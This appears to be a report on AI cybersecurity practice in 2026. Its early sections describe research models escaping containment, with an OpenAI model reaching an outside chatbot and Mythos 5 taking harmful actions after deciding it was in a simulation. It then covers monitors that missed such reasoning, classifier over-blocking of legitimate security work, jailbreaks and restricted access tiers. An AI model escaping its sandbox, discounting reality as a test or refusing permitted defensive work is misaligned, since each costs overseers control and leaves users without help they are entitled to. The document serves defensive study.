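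On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment contacted a chatbot outside the company while trying to answer a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until 1 October.

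The model did little damage, but it got out after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its research environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had announced stricter isolation on 18 August, along with an earlier two-week pause in some training. It had also set a rule that, for the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, and the September run lasted far longer than 30 minutes.

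### A procedure for hazardous tests

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have changed their practices since the summer, and the Australian government published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, in November. Their precautions overlap enough to combine into a single procedure.

The developer first decides whether the test is worth its risk. AISI used to allow internet access by default in this kind of test but now requires a justification. The Australian guidance recommends threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. For the hospital test, the developer would ask which real systems the model could reach if each barrier in turn failed. It has to ask again for every new model, because an arrangement that was safe with a weak model may not contain a stronger one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*,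 published during the September pause, proposes a similar check on training. It argues that no frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, should continue without structured safety documentation.

Testers then check that the agent can solve the task within the rules, and they tell it which systems it may attack. AISI has added such checks. If nobody knows whether a task has a solution, the agent needs an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task seems broken. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software. The Australian guidance still warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and the experiments with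 Mythos 5 support that advice.

The test runs offline unless the developer has approved an exception. For the hospital test, staff would copy the tools, manuals and software packages into the test network beforehand and put several independent barriers around that network. OpenAI designs its network so that taking over one program or service does not give an agent access to the internet or other internal networks. The Australian guidance adds that agents should have few permissions, and that their passwords or keys should expire soon and be quick for staff to revoke.

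Developers also need to test their barriers, so that they find weaknesses before an outsider is harmed. OpenAI had its strongest models attack its new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. If an outside partner builds the test, the partner's network needs the same scrutiny. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

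A monitoring system has to watch what the agents do during the test. AISI's agents had been active for three days before its general security monitoring caught them, so it has introduced monitoring that can flag or block actions while a test runs. OpenAI's monitoring has several stages. Simple detectors check every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it watches. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate after studying the incident closely.

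A monitor's effectiveness also depends on what it examines. Anthropic replayed its incidents to monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led them to treat the claim as true. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the same behaviour.

Someone must also have the authority and a working switch to stop a run. In September, a person knew of the alert within 18 minutes, but the run continued. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The Australian guidance advises testers to try their emergency shutdown in advance.

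If an agent does reach an outside organisation's systems, the developer should tell the organisation at once, even if the investigation has barely begun. A hospital cannot change stolen passwords or look for altered records until it knows about the intrusion. The Australian government did not learn of an intrusion for almost three months. Such delays have also led regulators to get involved, and the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain their models.

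These precautions remain largely voluntary. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to work out shared practices with developers rather than impose them. These practices could later inform formal standards.

### What safer tests cost

Making tests safer takes time, and a government tester that pauses for two months can miss the release of a model it most needs to examine. AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident and announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most testing that week. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause.

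An offline test may also understate what a real attacker could do. Someone attacking the hospital could read a newly published account of the Pixfold flaw, download a tool the testers did not think to include, or trick an employee into opening a file. Astra did better in OpenAI's trial, with web access, than in Irregular's offline tests, but the trial and the tests differed in too many other ways to show how much web access helped. A developer should treat an offline score as a lower bound, like a score from a small token budget.

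AISI is trying to keep some realism by building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, so that an agent can reach little beyond what the test requires. A developer could run the same tasks offline and with this limited access, then report how the results differ. For the few questions that need the open internet, it could run a short trial with people watching throughout. AISI's experience suggests that these observers would need to be able to block an action before it took effect, since its staff learned of the messages to real people only afterwards.

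If developers train and test models in increasingly realistic copies of the world, the models may become more likely to dismiss the real world as another copy. Anthropic's research model spent much of its run checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. Nobody has shown that realistic copies have this effect, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

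### Whether newer models stray less

Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, using a task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the rates may not apply to real networks.

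Later models did better on another Anthropic test, which places them in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security reported in November that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, and its low rate may partly depend on that suspicion.

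Even at the lower rate, the barriers remain important because developers run these tests many times. If a developer did 122 runs, as many as in AISI's test, and each had an independent 3.1% chance of going astray, the probability that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.969¹²², or about 98%.

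## Building safeguards against misuse and rating their failures

Once the dangerous tests are over, a developer switches the model's safeguards back on and releases it to customers. A few of them will want to attack someone, and much then depends on the safeguards. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which went only to a few trusted partners, and Anthropic relies on filters and other protections to keep the strongest hacking skills from everyone else.

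### What happens to a dangerous request

Suppose a criminal opens an account and asks Fable 5 for a picture file that exploits the caption bug in Pixfold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of protection against this kind of misuse. Each fails some of the time, so the company relies on the combination.

Anthropic trains Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests, but whether it refuses depends on how it interprets the request, and a criminal can lie about the purpose. Anthropic therefore adds classifiers that check both the user's requests and the model's answers. Checking the answers helps when an innocent-looking request leads to harmful output.

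If a classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Programmers blocked by mistake therefore still get some help. Criminals also get whatever the safeguards on Opus 4.8 let through, so the safety of this fallback depends on the weaker model.

Other protections apply to accounts. Anthropic controls who may use which model, gives some vetted partners a version with fewer filters, and bans customers it catches misusing its models. It also searches past activity for patterns of misuse. An attack on a hospital might take hundreds of requests that each look like ordinary system administration and are recognizable as an attack only when seen together. By then the attacker has some of the answers, but Anthropic can still close the account, warn the authorities and improve its classifiers.

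### Telling attackers from defenders

In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block, sorted into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding malware from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (hired break-ins), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block for now |
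| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, responding to an intrusion | Allow |

Even the prohibited category includes some defensive work. Security teams regularly practise evading detection and copying data out of a network to see whether anyone would notice. Anthropic still blocks requests for help with these tasks because it thinks such help benefits attackers far more than defenders.

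Blocking requests in the high-risk category is harder to justify from their text alone. A Pixfold maintainer and a criminal can send the same request, and a classifier that reads only the conversation cannot check who has permission. Anthropic says it will keep blocking this work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows to be defenders.

The line between high-risk and low-risk searches also depends on how hard a flaw is to find. When the request arrives, nobody knows what the model will find, so an input classifier can only estimate that difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum points out that what counts as an advanced skill today may become routine defensive practice. A developer therefore has to keep moving the line as other companies' models improve.

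### Why most blocks are mistakes

Attackers are a small minority of users, so even a very accurate classifier mostly blocks harmless requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and that the classifier blocks 99% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1 block in 100 would stop an attacker.

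At the same detection rate, false alarms would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 harmless requests for half of the blocked requests to be harmful.

Anthropic has instead accepted more false alarms. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the invented example, suppose a wider margin raises detection from 99% to 99.9% and false alarms from 1% to 5%. For every million requests, the classifier then stops about one more malicious request and wrongly blocks roughly 40,000 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if the extra malicious request would have helped someone shut down a hospital, but it wouldn't be if the attacker could have got the same answer from another model.

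After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this technique and is not a general detection rate. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but has not said how many more. The company reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

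A small failure rate can matter if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic expects the few answers that get past the new classifier to be too vague to help an attacker. A customer who triggers dozens of blocks in a row is also easy to notice if someone monitors accounts as well as individual requests.

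### What over-blocking costs defenders

Most people who ask an AI model for security help are defenders, according to *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026), by Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli of Scale AI, a company that tests models. The paper counts a model's refusal of a legitimate request as a failure.

Anthropic's own categories indicate that penetration testers, bug bounty hunters and engineers who check the security of industrial control systems lose most, because they cannot use Fable 5 for the main part of their work. For example, a security firm cannot use it to break into a hospital's patient portal, even if the hospital hired the firm to do so before criminals do. A maintainer may get help repairing a known bug, but not the working exploit that would show how urgent the repair is.

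Anthropic concedes that false alarms frustrate users, but its two posts on Fable 5's safeguards don't give a false-alarm rate or estimate how much defensive work false alarms prevent. Without these figures, outsiders cannot judge whether the safety margin is the right size. A developer could publish the share of blocked requests that turn out to be harmless on review, broken down by type of work.

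Some outside tests now measure both how often models answer harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that scores models on both and tests whether their refusals hold up against common tricks. The index covers harm in general, so it provides only limited evidence of how a model treats security professionals.

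### How other companies' safeguards compare

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 could each be bypassed for under $300. Newer models may do better or worse, but the results show that companies were protecting similarly advanced models very unevenly.

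A model that withstands one test may still fail another. A few days later, Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave, head of FAR.AI, wrote about a jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say this one was universal, meaning that it worked across a wide variety of harmful requests. On 30 June Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

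Attackers can also choose a model with weaker safeguards. Oathout and colleagues tested a range of models on 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%. A careful company can keep attackers from using abilities that only its model has, but attackers can still get ordinary help from other models.

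### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, so it expects people to keep finding them. Some jailbreaks only produce harmless answers that the safeguards would have blocked as a precaution, while a universal one makes a whole class of attacks possible. When a disputed jailbreak led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026, companies and officials had no agreed way to describe how serious it was.

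Software security has long had such a standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. In July, Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four criteria:

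- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up an expert, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets and types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
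- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, scores 0.

The raters add up the scores to get a starting level. They can raise it if the sum seems to understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0.

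Two invented cases show how this works. In one, a prompt posted on a public forum gets a model to write expert-level exploits for many kinds of software on the first attempt. In the other, a researcher spends months on a technique that gets the model to reveal only the Pixfold flaw, then reports the technique privately in March, before anyone else knows of the flaw.

| Criterion | Public prompt | Private Pixfold finding, in March | Same Pixfold finding, a year later |
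|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | High, as no other tool finds the flaw | 0, as ordinary scanners find it |
| Breadth | High | 0 | Not needed |
| Ease of weaponization | High | Low | Not needed |
| Discoverability | Full score | 0 | Not needed |
| Level | CJS-4 | Well below CJS-4, unless raters raise it | CJS-0 |

The public prompt gets the same rating as one of Anthropic's own examples, a shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The private finding's initial rating is low because it scores 0 on two criteria. Raters could still raise it because Anthropic allows this for a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, and thousands of websites depend on Pixfold.

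A year later the model gives the same answer, but that answer no longer helps an attacker who has a scanner. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that was publicly disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today.

This is a sensible way to decide which report to fix first. But if a careless company released a powerful model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models would be rated less severe, even though the hospital would be in more danger. A government should therefore not take a falling average rating as a sign that attacks are becoming less likely.

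### Who does the rating

The companies that drafted the scale also build or sell the models it would be used to judge, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome. In its tests, several less capable models could find the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding, and every model tested could reproduce the one exploit. The reported technique would therefore score at or near zero for capability gain. Anthropic may well be right about that, but it wrote the criterion just after it lost the use of its newest models because of that technique.

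Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to join in, but they object to companies grading their own failures. Developers like to advertise how well their models withstand attack, so they have a reason to understate how serious a successful attack was. The ban on lowering a starting level gives limited protection, because a company can still score the four criteria low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company that overruled the expert would need approval from its leadership and would have to include the case in published statistics.

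A wider group of companies has since taken up the rating effort. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system, modelled on CVSS, which also grades capability gains, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so their ratings are now more likely to be comparable, but the industry is still designing the system used to rate its own failures.

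### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

A company can only rate and fix the jailbreaks it knows about. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and has promised a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. These are good terms, except that Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic itself has warned that researchers may sell jailbreaks on the black market if they have no well-paid legitimate outlet.

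Both Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks related to biological and other weapons of mass destruction, but on stricter terms. Researchers must apply and sign agreements that forbid them to discuss flaws without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them. It is unclear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same flaw.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability reporting programme, arguing that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Instead, it asks users to report bad answers through buttons in the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak technique and no promise of a reply. They also dispute Google's argument, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

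Frontier Model Forum members exchange information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses under a March 2025 agreement, described in the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, but outsiders cannot tell how much they use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, rate them, inform every affected company at once and publish how long the fixes took. Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to the center, but it will work only if developers respond to the reports.

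### What misuse monitoring has caught

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a suspected state-sponsored group had used its models to carry out attacks largely without human help. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the operation as the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that by September 2026 every class of attacker the company had investigated, from intelligence services to lone individuals, was working this way. People still chose the targets and looked through the stolen data.

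In June 2026, Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March. Writing malware and similar tools was the most common use, at 67.3% of the accounts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic picked accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the percentage may not hold for all the accounts it banned.

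The September report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes several operations. In one, a Russian-speaking espionage group attacked more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. This kind of automation takes away much of the time defenders used to gain by learning to recognise a piece of malware.

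A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations and had Claude search for new flaws around the clock. One of its automated searches, aimed at network equipment, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

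All these attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, and credits their safeguards. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards work, because Fable 5 was on general release for only about nine weeks of the nine months and Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices. Older models also need good safeguards. The cases show that they are capable enough to help with serious attacks, and one of them receives the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block.

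Stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model, are a particular problem for monitoring because attacks made with them appear to come from the keys' owners. The owners also pay for the computing power the thieves use. Customers sometimes leave their keys in published software or on poorly protected servers. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign against European parties and media entirely on stolen keys. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others.

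Checking a customer's identity when an account opens does not stop someone else from later using a stolen key, so developers also have to watch for sudden changes in how an account behaves. Customers need to guard their keys as carefully as their passwords. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting services and users to secure the systems they control.

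Some thieves want better models as well as free computing. One Russian-speaking criminal stole keys from a company that worked with AI models, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased version of Claude, but every attempt failed. Anthropic has seen other groups try to reach restricted models through suppliers, outside testers and programmes that give trusted users special access.

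## Deciding who gets the less restricted model

Penetration testers and some maintainers need abilities for honest work that the filters block for most users. A developer that wants to help them has to decide who may use a less restricted model, knowing that some of that access may end up with the wrong people. Thieves target suppliers and trusted users because they have this access.

### Four ways to release a model

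| Option | Who gains | Who is left out | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release with filters | Anyone with an account, for coding and routine defence | Penetration testers and others who need exploits | Answers that get past the filters |
| Tiers of verified users | Professionals who can prove who they are and what they do | People without the right documents, employer or track record | Access through stolen accounts or dishonest members |
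| Closed group of chosen organisations | Makers of widely used software, operators of critical systems | Everyone the developer does not pick | Access through any member's staff or suppliers |
| No release | The developer, which can search for flaws itself | All outside defenders | The model's weights, if someone steals them |

Developers combine these options. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and reserves its Mythos models for users it has vetted. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra generally in September, but Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company did not make all of the model's cyber abilities equally available. Withholding a model helps only until somebody else builds a similar one, and until then the developer has to find the flaws in other people's software alone.

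### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a closed group. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing with eleven launch partners: Apple; the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network equipment maker Cisco; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code.

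The $100 million in usage credits covered most of the early work. After that, members pay $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. An attempt that used 50 million tokens, the budget in the UK government's hardest tests, would cost between $1,250 and $6,250 before any discounts. That is a negligible sum for JPMorganChase but a noticeable one for a volunteer project. In return, partners agreed to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

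All eleven launch partners are based in the United States, and most are very large. Anthropic chose organisations like these for their reach. If Apple fixes a flaw in its phones, it protects everyone who installs the update. For the same reason, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries in June, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were also given the model.

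Choosing members by reach works well for shared software. Giving Pixfold's maintainers access, for example, would help thousands of websites at once. Choosing this way does much less for weaknesses that exist in only one place, such as a badly configured server at the hospital, because nobody at Pixfold can see that server. Anthropic acknowledged the shortfall in June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, writing that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

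### Anthropic's three tiers

Until 6 October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offered a single level of access to the company's less capable models. Anthropic expanded the program that day, and Glasswing members moved into the highest of three new tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the tiers as of early December.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
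|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

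Every tier includes the newest model, Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that loosen from one tier to the next. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid account, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Most volunteer maintainers can meet these requirements if they can pay for the usage.

An applicant for Red Team Access must also confirm that it runs background checks and uses company-controlled devices, among other precautions. A testing firm needs evidence of its work as well, such as a recognised accreditation or credit for a recently published vulnerability. A small firm without either can still apply if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can show a recent report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

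Approved users may use the model only on systems they have permission to test. Anthropic bans some activities at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. It normally keeps records of members' use to check for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Security firms need separate approval to use the model for clients.

The rules also limit how long a stolen API key stays useful. Defense Access now accepts only keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December it will accept no API keys, and members will have to use short-lived credentials, which a thief could use for much less time.

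Even with these limits, about 5,000 people could use the least restricted version of Mythos if all of the roughly 200 Glasswing members filled their 25 places. Any of them could be bribed, tricked or careless. The limits reduce the number of people an attacker can target and make unusual activity easier to trace, but they cannot prevent every leak.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI set out to admit far more people through Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February 2026 alongside a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and teams that needed even fewer restrictions could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

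A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it would expand its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much smaller group. OpenAI added higher tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that refuses less and can examine a program without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company promised to use clear, objective criteria and to automate the checks over time.

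OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example from May of what each access level allowed. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and asked for a demonstration exploit. The ordinary version refused, but the version for verified users wrote it. When then asked to try the exploit on a live website, the verified users' version also refused. The most permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, prepared the attack and tested it on a local server. The request included no proof that the user owned the website, so safety at that level depends heavily on which users OpenAI has approved.

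Many defenders still ran into refusals over the summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August OpenAI reorganised the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with looser safeguards for work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds special cyber models for writing exploits and carrying out authorised break-ins.

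The Blue and Red tiers differ more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models responded in tests to advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits: 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber under Red, 2.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue, and 1.5% for the public version of Sol. Blue may save a malware analyst many interruptions, but by this measure a penetration tester gains almost nothing from it.

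OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, at first only to selected Red customers. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. To use the model, an organisation needs separate approval in addition to Red and must send its requests from internet addresses it has registered.

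### Who can use OpenAI's newest models

OpenAI no longer accepts applications for Red from individuals, with some exceptions. In late November, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several older models. Users generally had to belong to an organisation with Red approval to get fewer refusals on Astra or the newer GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, although OpenAI was letting some individual researchers test Astra early.

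The two companies have therefore partly swapped positions since April. An independent bug hunter can now get Anthropic's newest Mythos model for defensive work, but is usually subject to the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI has good reason to be careful with models it rates Critical, but it still falls short of its promise to leave the decision to objective criteria. It also considers an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a security company with thousands of customers can show more easily than a small water utility that protects only itself.

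Members may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not share their access. Daybreak stays off until an administrator or user turns it on. Since September, individuals have had to use hardware security keys, which are small devices that resist phishing.

Monitoring has also caused friction. In late October, OpenAI told Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some feared they would be training a competitor. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, as saying that members can still opt out of training and that OpenAI will use the data only to prevent abuse. Developers need records to catch members who turn to crime, but a defender's records may describe unfixed flaws, so the company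 has to guard them as closely as the model itself.

Vetting users also doesn't stop the model from attacking systems it has no permission to attack. An honest tester could authorize GPT-6 Cyber to attack one server, and the model could then move on to another company's. OpenAI therefore included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident in the model's training to teach it which systems to leave alone. OpenAI also advises customers to run such models in isolated environments.

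### Google, Microsoft and xAI

Google's Fairwind Program resembles Glasswing more than Daybreak. It serves a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security companies, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists healthcare and telecommunications providers among the groups that get priority. Some partners get special Gemini models for cyber work. Shao reports that Google also offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon, one of its most capable models, without cyber guardrails.

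Microsoft is a Glasswing partner and also supplies Anthropic's models to approved customers through its cloud service. SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, has joined an alliance for open defensive tools and published the code of its coding agent, according to Basenor's *xAI Joins Open Secure AI Alliance*. The alliance formed after the Hugging Face incident, when investigators' reliance on closed AI tools had become a concern. Anyone can use an open tool, so the alliance's approach avoids having to decide who deserves access.

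### Companies that choose their customers' rivals

A security firm with GPT-6 Cyber can offer its clients searches that firms without it cannot match. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI's first list of Trusted Access participants, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), names 17 organisations. Eight are large American banks or investment firms, and five of the 17 were also Glasswing launch partners. OpenAI gave grants to smaller security companies at the same time, so the list does not cover the whole programme.

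The AI companies also profit from the market they are shaping. The research firm Gartner forecast that spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion, and Shao notes that OpenAI hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. A developer could favour its biggest customers and cite safety as the reason, and outsiders would struggle to detect it. OpenAI states that buying its products does not guarantee access, which at least gives outsiders a rule to hold it to.

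Anthropic publishes detailed lists of the evidence it wants, and a rejected applicant can try again after seven days. But it can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion", and some grounds for refusal depend on its opinion of a country or customer. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that somebody could force an organisation to share its access, and advises extra caution towards firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence services or police. Those concerns are reasonable, but a refused firm cannot appeal to an independent body. Developers could publish how many applicants they accept, by country and organisation size. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects of this kind, and such a body could also hear appeals.

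### Getting results to people without access

Small utilities and hospitals often have nobody who could use an unrestricted model well, so they may gain more from a service that uses one for them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes this approach. A customer gives a scanning product some code, Mythos searches it in the background, and the customer gets back a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask Mythos for an exploit.

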